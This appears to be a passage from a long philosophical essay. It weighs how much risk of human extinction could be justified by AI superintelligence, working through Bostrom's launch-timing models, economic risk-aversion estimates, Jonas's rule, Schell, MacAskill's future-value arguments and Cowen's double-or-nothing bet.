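*A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006) estimates γ from how much people work. If extra money quickly lost its value, people would work much less when their wages rose. Studies of working hours imply an average γ of about 1, and a value above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply after a raise than those studies show. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people spread their consumption over time. After correcting for selective publication, it finds an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

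These estimates fall on both sides of 1, where the answer changes most. At exactly 1, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and mentions that economists often use values above 1. That reaction is sensible, but it means the chosen value rests partly on a moral judgment about the gamble, so the calculation cannot independently support that judgment.

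All of these estimates are also hard to extend to human extinction, because they come from wages, savings and investments, where people risk part of their income. The economist Laura Schechter offered people in Paraguay gambles for moderate sums and compared their choices with their incomes. The average γ was 1.92 if she assumed that they could not save, but in the thousands if she assumed, more realistically, that they could. One explanation is that people dislike small losses for reasons that have little to do with how much they need the money. If so, their choices about small gambles are weak evidence of how they would choose in large ones.

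Economists do not base their estimates of γ on the few people rich enough to consume 55 times as much as today's average American. A person could accept that γ is 1 over the range of ordinary incomes, so that each doubling of consumption is as good as the last, and still believe that money stops helping at ten times today's consumption. By the table for the single gamble, she would then accept a risk of at most 28%, however rich the technology might make her.

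Growiec and Prettner point out a further difficulty, which is that γ in their model describes both how evenly people like to spread their consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should accept. It is not obvious that one number can describe both. Someone who saves carefully for retirement might be either willing or unwilling to risk human extinction.

### Who gets the wealth

These models assume that everyone shares the gains equally. Suppose instead that a tenth of the population becomes infinitely rich and everyone else stays as they are. With v = 6 and γ = 2, the average gain falls from 1 to 0.1, and the break-even risk drops from 14% to 1.6%. Even that figure is an average across the population, and the nine-tenths who gain nothing should accept no risk at all.

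This is a realistic worry, because most people depend on wages, and the AI that produces great wealth may also do their jobs. Jones replies that a vastly richer society would have plenty to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. But people would have to accept the risk of extinction before any of the new wealth was redistributed, with only a promise that it would be.

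The models also leave the decision to a single planner who cares about everyone. But it may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who Growiec and Prettner think are unusually willing to take existential risks. They may also feel that competitors leave them no choice. Jones makes a similar point in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He adds that AI companies would not bear all the harm from the dangers they create, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

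The utility function implies that rich founders should be more cautious than anyone else. If γ is 2, a person who already consumes 100 times the American average should accept a risk of at most one in 700 for unlimited wealth, because her utility is already close to its maximum. If such people knowingly accept a 10% risk, the value of extra money to them cannot explain it unless their γ is much lower than 2. They may believe that someone else would build the technology anyway, or hope for something other than money, such as a longer life.

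## The reply that the present is already fatal

Jonas's conditional rule forbids a gamble with everyone's lives if people could refuse it and still live acceptably. Bostrom denies that refusing leaves people in an acceptable position. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

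This is the point of his comparison with heart surgery. He expects that a superintelligence that shared human aims would cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, the benefit is not surplus.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. By the break-even formula, with death counted as zero, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

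The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. At a constant yearly risk m, people live 1/m years on average, so refusing is worth q₀/m₀ and winning is worth q₁/m₁. The break-even risk is therefore

p = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

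| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, since a million years would raise the limit only from 97% to 99.996%. The model's assumption that catastrophe means death matters more. An AI could instead keep people alive in misery, which could be worse than death. If that outcome were as bad as success would be good, the limit would fall to 49%. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with ours, might not kill everybody. People could then tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of death.

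A life of 1,400 years may also be worth less than 35 times as much as one of 40. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. This curvature applies to years of life, unlike the γ that economists use for consumption. The value of a life of x years is then proportional to x^0.74, so the longer life is worth about 14 times as much, and the limit falls only from 97% to 93%. If people gain just 20 years, it falls from 33% to 26%.

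Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. With a curvature of 0.26, they would refuse that gamble but accept it if the risk of death were 39%. Many people would surely refuse that too. Lowering the limit for 1,400 years to 10% would require a curvature of about 0.97. The health economists' estimates are far lower, but nobody they studied could expect to live for a thousand years.

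Impatience makes a bigger difference. If people discount their own future by 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as this one. The prospect of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 years of life today, and the prospect of 40 years is worth 18. By Bostrom's formulas, the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom devotes most of his paper to whether people should wait for safer superintelligence at the risk of dying first, as a heart patient might wait for a better surgeon. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year and that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them 40 more years on average.

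Waiting makes sense as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. If r is the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than that, people should launch at once. The table shows what this formula implies for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
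| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Waiting helps little when research is very slow, because people die faster than the risk falls. When research is very fast, it soon removes most of the danger. The longest waits therefore come when the initial risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace.

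The second row shows that the best launch date in the model can still carry a high risk. With a starting risk of 50%, people do best to wait nearly nine years and then launch at a 32% risk of killing everyone. This gives those now alive an average of about 774 more years of life, compared with 700 if they launch immediately. If they waited 50 years, the risk would be under 4%, but 71% of them would already have died, and the average would be only 414 years.

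These results overstate how many people would die during a short wait. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Although the average person has 40 years left, death rates are low among the young and much higher among the old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula for the second row would delay the launch until the risk had fallen to about 12%. That limit would rise as the people now alive grew older.

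Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life and curvature. The next table adds these assumptions one after another to the same example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 years | 32% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
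| Curvature of 0.26 | 9 years | 31% |

Discounting lengthens the wait at first because it shrinks the value of distant centuries, while death in the near future remains almost as bad as before. But people who discount the future also dislike waiting for a better life. If life after the launch is twice as good, a 3% discount rate shortens the wait in this example from about eight and a half years to six.

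Even an unlimited improvement in the quality of life would not always justify an immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 5% a year, people should still wait whenever the risk is above 52%. A better life after launch gives them more reason to want to survive to enjoy it, and a safer launch improves their chances.

### A pause at the last stage

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up when developers first have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

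On these assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause of months or a few years between building the system and releasing it widely. Building the system sooner can also make sense, because a year of research before it exists improves safety less than a year just afterwards. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one case where developers would have the system in five years, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

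With safety tests, developers can adjust the length of the pause to what they find. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Before the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. A single pass therefore cannot show that a system is safe, but repeated failures can show that it is very dangerous. Under the best policy, developers usually launch within a year or two, and wait longer if the system keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

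Bostrom's advice to hurry is easier to follow than his advice to then pause. Competition already pushes developers to hurry, and Bostrom thinks any leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause alone for long. If developers hurry and then fail to pause, they lose the rapid safety progress that was supposed to justify hurrying.

He also worries about government-imposed pauses. Dangerous work might move to military projects or less cooperative countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. If computers kept improving during the ban, AI might advance explosively once it ended. For reasons like these, he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

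### Different patients

A launch date that suits the average person will not suit everybody. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. By Bostrom's basic formula, people with 10 years left should want to launch immediately, while people with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 15 years. Poor and miserable people also have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose.

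Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, since benefits to old, sick or poor people would count for more. The conclusion is less clear if we judge how well off people are by how long they have already lived. A girl of 10 has lived far fewer years than a man of 80, and an early launch puts her remaining decades at risk.

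Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. This view would make the best wait for superintelligence considerably longer, because superintelligence would offer less and the young could lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

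These patients evidently valued their lives, even in poor health. But someone can badly want another year without needing a thousand more, so their answers are better evidence against a fixed limit of 70 years than for the value of living to 1,400.

Like the economists' models of wealth, these calculations assume that everyone shares the benefit. If only a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would still justify a risk of up to 77%, although most people would gain nothing.

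### Is ageing the greatest evil?

The surgery analogy makes refusal look worse than it is for most people. The heart patient has only a few months to live. If she would live six months without surgery and 20 years with it, her break-even risk is 97.5%, almost the same as in Bostrom's model. But hers is high because she would die so soon without surgery, whereas the average person in the model has 40 years left and would accept a high risk only because the benefit is so large. An operation with a 32% risk of death would have to offer a healthy woman of 33 an extraordinary benefit.

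Jonas's conditional rule treats these two cases differently because the heart patient is trying to avert something terrible, while the healthy woman, if she can expect a normal life, is trying to improve on a life that most people consider acceptable. Fewer than one in a hundred people now alive will die in the next year, and only some of those deaths could be called premature. By this reasoning, superintelligence would meet an urgent need for some people and provide a surplus benefit for most.

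Bostrom can reply that the healthy woman will one day be in the patient's position, when it may be too late to develop a cure. He can also say that people accept ageing only because they have never had a choice. If an infection killed everyone at 30, its victims might also call 30 years a full life, and we would think them mistaken.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks ageing is harmless because it is normal. But it does not show that ageing is the greatest evil in Jonas's sense, which is an evil people cannot live with. People usually live with ageing for decades, and most would rather have an ordinary life than none. A person can therefore regard ageing as a great evil and still think that it does not justify risking everybody's life.

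The reply also depends on whether there is a safer cure. Bostrom calculates that if medicine were to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years to launch superintelligence with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would cause today. The benefit of superintelligence would then be largely surplus, since most people could live long enough to get it at much less risk.

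Critics complain that Bostrom tests this possibility without estimating how likely it is. They also mention cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer, but he notes that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which is another reason to place any pause late.

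### The patient and the species

Jonas would let some patients risk a radical cure that might kill them, but he wants humanity to prefer imperfect palliatives, which relieve an illness without curing it. Ordinary medicine is a palliative for mortality, since it postpones death but never prevents it.

Jonas and Bostrom have different patients in mind. If the patient is each living person, ordinary medicine will certainly fail in the end, and a radical cure may be the only hope. But ordinary medicine has worked well enough for humanity as a whole, because children have replaced the people who died. Humanity has always consisted of mortal people, and their deaths do not mean that the species is dying.

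Gambles that earlier generations could have taken illustrate the difference. Suppose a generation with 40 years left could try a project with a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, a 30% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise no effect. The expected length of life is 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.69 × 40 = 41.6 years, so under the simple model the project is worth trying. If it had no effect, the next generation would have the same reason to try again. After ten generations of trying, there would be a 94% chance that humanity was extinct and a 3% chance that the project had succeeded.

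By this standard, each generation would have done what was best for its own members, but together they would almost certainly have ended the species. We are alive partly because earlier generations did not, or could not, take such gambles. Bostrom's proposal is more attractive than this one, because he thinks an aligned superintelligence very likely could extend life. But a rule that counts only the people now alive places no value on anyone existing after them.

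Jonas also thinks that people can value the survival of others above their own. Later in the same chapter, he writes that someone who dies to save another person, or for humanity, still chooses existence over nonexistence. The gamble on superintelligence reverses this sacrifice, since people would risk humanity's existence to prolong their own lives.

Bostrom says he leaves the impersonal analysis to future work. He mentions that superintelligence could protect humanity from other catastrophes, in which case the species might also need it to survive. But showing this would require comparing the dangers to humanity with and without AI, and his models measure only how long and how well living people can expect to live.

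### Killing most people so that the rest live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Critics conclude that, under the simple model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people if the remaining 3% each got 1,400 years of life. With eight billion people alive, 7.76 billion would die and 240 million would survive, but the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40.

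Nearly everyone would call this an atrocity. Yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the 240 million survivors could have children and carry on human culture. Someone who cares even slightly about future generations would then have to think that the gamble is worse than the atrocity.

Bostrom has replied that he meant the simple model to show only that a launch with a risk below 97% raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He adds that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He also notes that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. In the atrocity, a few people get enormously long lives and the rest are killed, while in the gamble everyone shares the same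 fate.

The first reply makes the objection less extreme without removing it. Several of the more detailed calculations still support launching at a risk of around 30%, and the matching atrocity would kill about 2.4 billion people. The reply about killing is more convincing, but if the way people die matters as well as how many die, then life expectancy alone cannot show that a launch is permissible. A company that releases a system it believes has a 30% chance of killing everyone is also doing something to people, and Jonas could ask what gives it the right.

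The two cases do differ in inequality, but this is a weak reason to prefer the gamble, because the gamble would achieve equality mainly by killing the people who would otherwise survive.

### Children, posterity and the choice of surgery

People want long and pleasant lives for themselves, but they also want their children to live well and the world to go on after them. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives on launch timing may roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might accept an earlier one for hers.

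The wish that the world should not end doesn't cancel out in this way, because nobody has an opposite wish of similar strength. Bostrom agrees that this wish would require a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex view, and does not claim that it is correct all things considered. He finds it useful to work out what each part of such a view implies. In defense of the person-affecting view, he observes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

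Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best launch date later. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, suppose that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Their life expectancy would still be nearly 700 years.

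Häggström doubts that most people share the preferences in Bostrom's models. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects people to find the question absurd and to reject even a 1% risk. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the models have to represent these preferences correctly. Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they want and would choose the gamble if they thought clearly, and he finds such paternalism unacceptable when pursuing the promised benefit could kill everyone.

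Häggström is also angry about the order in which Bostrom has published his work. Bostrom can say that he only calculated what one moral view implies, but Häggström blames him for studying that view now and leaving future generations for a later paper, which may come too late. Häggström fears that Amodei and other powerful people will use the argument to justify going faster. Bostrom concedes that people may well quote his conclusions without the qualifications. That would misuse the paper, but the paper makes this easy by presenting its opening comparison with surgery as a general truth rather than a consequence of one moral view.

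Another objection to the comparison is that patients choose their own surgery. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient because the odds were good would be committing a crime. Bostrom replies that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that someone can still work out the odds to help her decide. He treats what would be good for people and who should choose as separate questions, and he expects that the actual decision will not come from an ideal process anyway.

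That fairly describes what his models can do, but it means they cannot justify a launch by a company that has asked nobody. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before a launch, though he would not require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a complete ban. Even a well-informed majority would be hard to form, because 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds could agree on every number in the model and still have reason to vote for different launch dates.

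## Whether a large enough prize can outweigh the stake

Bostrom's surgery calculations count only people alive today. If we also count everyone who might live later, both the loss from extinction and the prize for success become far greater. Both sides have therefore appealed to the size of the future. Some opponents of risky projects argue that the loss is infinite, so no finite gain can match it. Some supporters argue that the best futures would be so large, or so good, that people should accept a great risk to reach them.

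### Jonas's correction of Pascal

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists. Believers lose only some earthly pleasures if God does not exist, but gain eternal happiness if God does. Pascal writes in *Infini rien*, the fragment containing this wager, that the finite shrinks to nothing beside the infinite. Even a small chance of eternal happiness should then outweigh any finite sacrifice.

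A modern gambler could use this reasoning against Jonas. If superintelligence might let people live forever, even a one-in-a-million chance of success has infinite expected value, which would outweigh the loss of eight billion finite lives.

Jonas replies that Pascal overlooked a possible loss. Anything that exists, even a short earthly life, is infinitely great compared with nothing, so someone who sacrifices this life for an eternity that may not exist can also lose something infinite. He also argues that what is completely uncertain cannot outweigh the relative certainty of what already exists. He applies the same thought to technology, where people would risk losing everything for a chance of a finite gain.

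This correction fits humanity better than it fits Pascal's believer, who gives up some pleasures but goes on living. It also depends on an odd sense of "infinite". Forty years of life may be infinitely many times as long as no life, but a woman who dies forty years early suffers a finite loss of forty years. Expected value depends on such differences, not on ratios. If being infinitely greater than nothing made a loss infinite, every death would be an infinite loss, and nobody could justify even the small risk of death involved in driving a friend across town.

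If both the gain and the loss are infinite, the break-even formula divides infinity by infinity, which has no definite answer. It doesn't help that what already exists is more certain than the gain, because 1% of infinity is as large as 99% of it. Jonas's rule rests on duty, so he does not try to repair the calculation. The comparison with Pascal illustrates his rule but does not support it.

### A fraction of infinity

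In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) relied more directly on infinity. He conceded that extinction might be unlikely, since war might never come, the two sides might hold back some of their weapons, and the ozone layer and the rest of nature might withstand the damage. But he thought this risk differed in kind from all others, because people had always run their risks within "the frame of life", which extinction would shatter. The probability may be a fraction, he argued, but the stake is infinite, "and a fraction of infinity is still infinity." He concluded that possible and certain extinction are morally the same.

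If the value of losing is minus infinity, the break-even risk is zero for any finite prize. Jonas's absolute rule requires this result, but it has serious drawbacks. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss is exactly as bad as an even chance, so a treaty that cut the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.001% would achieve nothing by this measure. And if every available option carries some risk, all of them are infinitely bad, so the calculation gives no basis for choosing among them.

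People are in that position with nuclear weapons, as Schell himself shows in his next chapter. He imagines a council with the power to do whatever is necessary to save humanity. It destroys all the weapons, the factories that make them, the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints. Physicists would still know how a bomb works, so somebody could rebuild the arsenals within a few decades. Abolition therefore reduces the danger without ending it. By the arithmetic of infinity, that makes it no better than an arms race, which Schell obviously did not believe.

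Schell could avoid this result by comparing the probabilities of extinction first and looking at other benefits only when those probabilities are equal. Abolition would then be the better choice because it makes extinction less likely. But he would have to give up his claim that possible and certain extinction are morally the same. Other benefits would also almost never count, because hardly any two policies carry exactly the same risk. Unless some risks are small enough to ignore, people would have to forgo a cure for malaria if it raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

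Schell called his remark about infinity a "mathematical analogy". He also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on it, which is that if humanity loses this gamble, no one will ever get another chance. That loss may be enormous but still finite, in which case people can weigh it against other things.

### Why a vast future favors caution

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how large the prize might be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling there. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

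Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. For someone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible, bringing settlement forward by one second could apparently do more than giving a fortune to charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now could speed up or delay settlement by only a few decades. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. A one-point drop in the chance of having that future would lose at least as much in expectation. Bostrom therefore holds that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

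By the same reasoning, a technology that brings the good future a century sooner justifies an added risk of at most about one in ten million, because it gains 100 years out of a billion. In some of Bostrom's later calculations, which count only people alive today, launching superintelligence is worth a risk of around 30%, about three million times as high.

He had foreseen the difference in 2003. Someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before they can benefit. But someone who counts all possible lives should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

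The figure of ten million years depends on how long humanity would last if it survived the present dangers. If it then faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every century, it would last about 1,000 centuries on average, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 1,000 years. If the chance of extinction were 20% every century, humanity would last about five centuries, and the same increase would be worth a delay of only five years. *Astronomical Waste* therefore supports caution most strongly if people can expect to become very safe later. But even 1,000 years is far longer than any pause anyone has seriously proposed.

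Bostrom also assumes that future lives would be worth living, and he sets aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. Allowing for that possibility would bring back the problems with Schell's arithmetic.

### The chance of an acceptable outcome

In his 2002 and 2013 papers on existential risk, Bostrom proposed a simple rule of maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe.

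Bostrom's rule can rank dangerous options, which Jonas's absolute rule cannot do. If an asteroid has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and the only defence against it has a 1% chance of doing so, someone who follows Bostrom's rule will use the defence.

Bostrom contrasts his rule with maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People cannot eliminate existential risk, so the worst outcome of every option is extinction. Followers of maximin would then have to assume that the end is coming and choose whatever is most enjoyable until then. Schell's advice to act as though using nuclear weapons would certainly end the species has a similar defect. It doesn't by itself favor abolition, because people might rebuild the weapons and use them. To prefer abolition, he has to compare how likely nuclear war is with and without it.

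Bostrom offers his rule only as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims besides survival. How cautious the rule is depends on which outcomes count as acceptable. If ordinary human happiness would realize only a tenth of humanity's potential, a future that could never offer anything better would itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone following the rule might then have to risk extinction to escape a peaceful and prosperous world.

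### When a safe future is worth little

William MacAskill thinks that most futures in which humanity survives may fall that far short. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which opens a series of his essays, illustrates this with an example. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and can then expect a future a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

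MacAskill uses these figures to argue for more work on the quality of the future, not for risking survival, but they can also support such a risk. If a safe future is worth 10% of the best one, and a risky project will either achieve the best one or end humanity, the project breaks even at a 90% risk of extinction. The break-even risk is 50% if the safe future is worth half as much as the best, and 10% if it is worth nine-tenths. The impersonal view therefore favors caution when caution only delays a great future, but it can favor the gamble when the alternative is a permanently mediocre future.

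In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, with no war and very little suffering. They think such a world could still be mediocre, missing most of the value a future could have. People there might treat conscious computer programs as property without realizing that this is wrong, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, a few moderate failures are enough to lose most of that value. A future that scores 80% on each of five factors is worth only 33% of the best.

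About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, even a perfect civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Someone who holds this view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical.

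An upper limit on value could prevent this, but they find that most limits don't make a near-best future much easier to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilizations, humanity adds so little to the total that its contribution still counts almost in proportion to its size. A low limit on humanity's own contribution could make common-sense utopia nearly as good as the best future, but they think such views have serious problems.

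To compare such views, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a safer and a riskier option. The safer one gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The table uses values from another of their examples, which sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 if value has no limit and 0.8 if it has an upper limit. The dystopia is worth −1, or −10,000 if only good things have a limit.

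| Limits on value | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Upper and lower | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Upper only | 0.77 | −999 |

People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to gamble. Those who are unsure which row is right cannot simply average the numbers, because giving extinction and the best future the same two values in every row is arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several other scales, and the safer option comes out ahead on some and the riskier one on others.

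The last row also shows how much the answer depends on futures worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never give a negative value, although people could easily create a future with negative value. Considering only the best future and extinction leaves out what may be the worst result of losing the gamble.

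Another difficulty with arguing from the size of the prize is that Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles. On this definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as common-sense utopia only if an even chance of that future or extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. A person who would refuse this gamble after careful thought therefore denies that the near-best future is more than twice as good. Nobody can measure the two futures first and then use the result to show that she must accept the gamble. Facts about galaxies or digital minds might change her judgment, but her horror at the gamble is also evidence of what she values.

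MacAskill himself wants humanity to aim first for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low and many futures are still possible. From there, people could work out which futures are best and move towards them. A safe future could therefore improve, whereas the break-even risk of 90% assumed that it would stay at 10% of the best future's value forever. Suppose that people who refuse the gamble have an even chance of reaching the best future later by a safe route. Refusing is then worth 55% of the best future, and the break-even risk is 45%. If their chance is 95%, the break-even risk falls to 4.5%.

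The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that even a wait of thousands of years would sacrifice very little. So someone who counts all future lives has a strong case for risking human survival only if refusing would permanently rule out the best futures, or if waiting is itself dangerous.

### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was willing to consider such a gamble. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral when social welfare is at stake. Cowen then offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing.

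Bankman-Fried raised some doubts about the set-up but went along with the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence. Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, reports that Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding FTX customers. His crime does not show that his answer was wrong, so the bet must be assessed separately.

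Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The chance that anything is left falls by nearly half.

| Rounds | Chance of survival | Earths if humanity survives | Expected number of Earths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but humanity has only about one chance in 840 of still existing. Someone who values each Earth equally and maximizes expected value should still play an eleventh round and every round after that. If she never stops, humanity is certain to die out, which is worse than any plan that ends after a fixed number of rounds.

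Repetition is only part of what makes the bet look absurd. If Cowen had offered the ten rounds as a single draw, with one chance in 840 of 1,024 Earths and nothing otherwise, the odds and the prize would be the same, and few people would find the offer more attractive. Many would refuse even the first round, which carries a 49% chance of killing eight billion people for the sake of a second Earth that nobody on this one needs. Jonas's conditional rule forbids the first round as firmly as the tenth.

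Repeated bets show why staking everything differs from staking a part. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, another forum post, compares doubling or losing everything with the Kelly strategy, in which a gambler stakes only part of her money each time. If she has a 51% chance of doubling her stake, the Kelly strategy is to risk 2% of what she has. Even after ten losses in a row, she keeps 82% of her money and can go on playing. Cowen's game doesn't allow this, because every round stakes all of humanity's existence. The post treats a taste for risk as a preference like any other. That may be right when a gambler bets her own savings, but it doesn't entitle her to impose her taste on everyone else.

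If value had an upper limit, a person who maximizes expected value would eventually stop playing. Suppose each Earth counts fully up to a total of ten, and further ones add nothing. She would then stop at eight Earths, because a 51% chance of ten is worth only 5.1. But reaching eight Earths takes three rounds, which together carry an 87% chance of destroying everything.

Refusing the first round requires much less, only that the second Earth be worth slightly less than the first. At 96% of the first Earth's value, the bet is already no better than declining. Cowen's odds are so close to even that his bet is a weak test of anyone's principles. A harder test would offer the best future imaginable at the same 51% odds. To refuse that too, someone who maximizes expected value must think the best possible future is less than twice as good as the present.

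A person can maximize expected value and still decline the bet if she denies that two Earths are twice as good as one, so the bet alone does not refute expected value. It counts against Bankman-Fried's combination of two beliefs, that value rises in proportion to the number of happy people and that nobody should mind taking risks with it. Someone who keeps the first belief and still refuses the bet must either give extra weight to the worst outcomes or hold, as Jonas does, that some stakes are not ours to gamble with.

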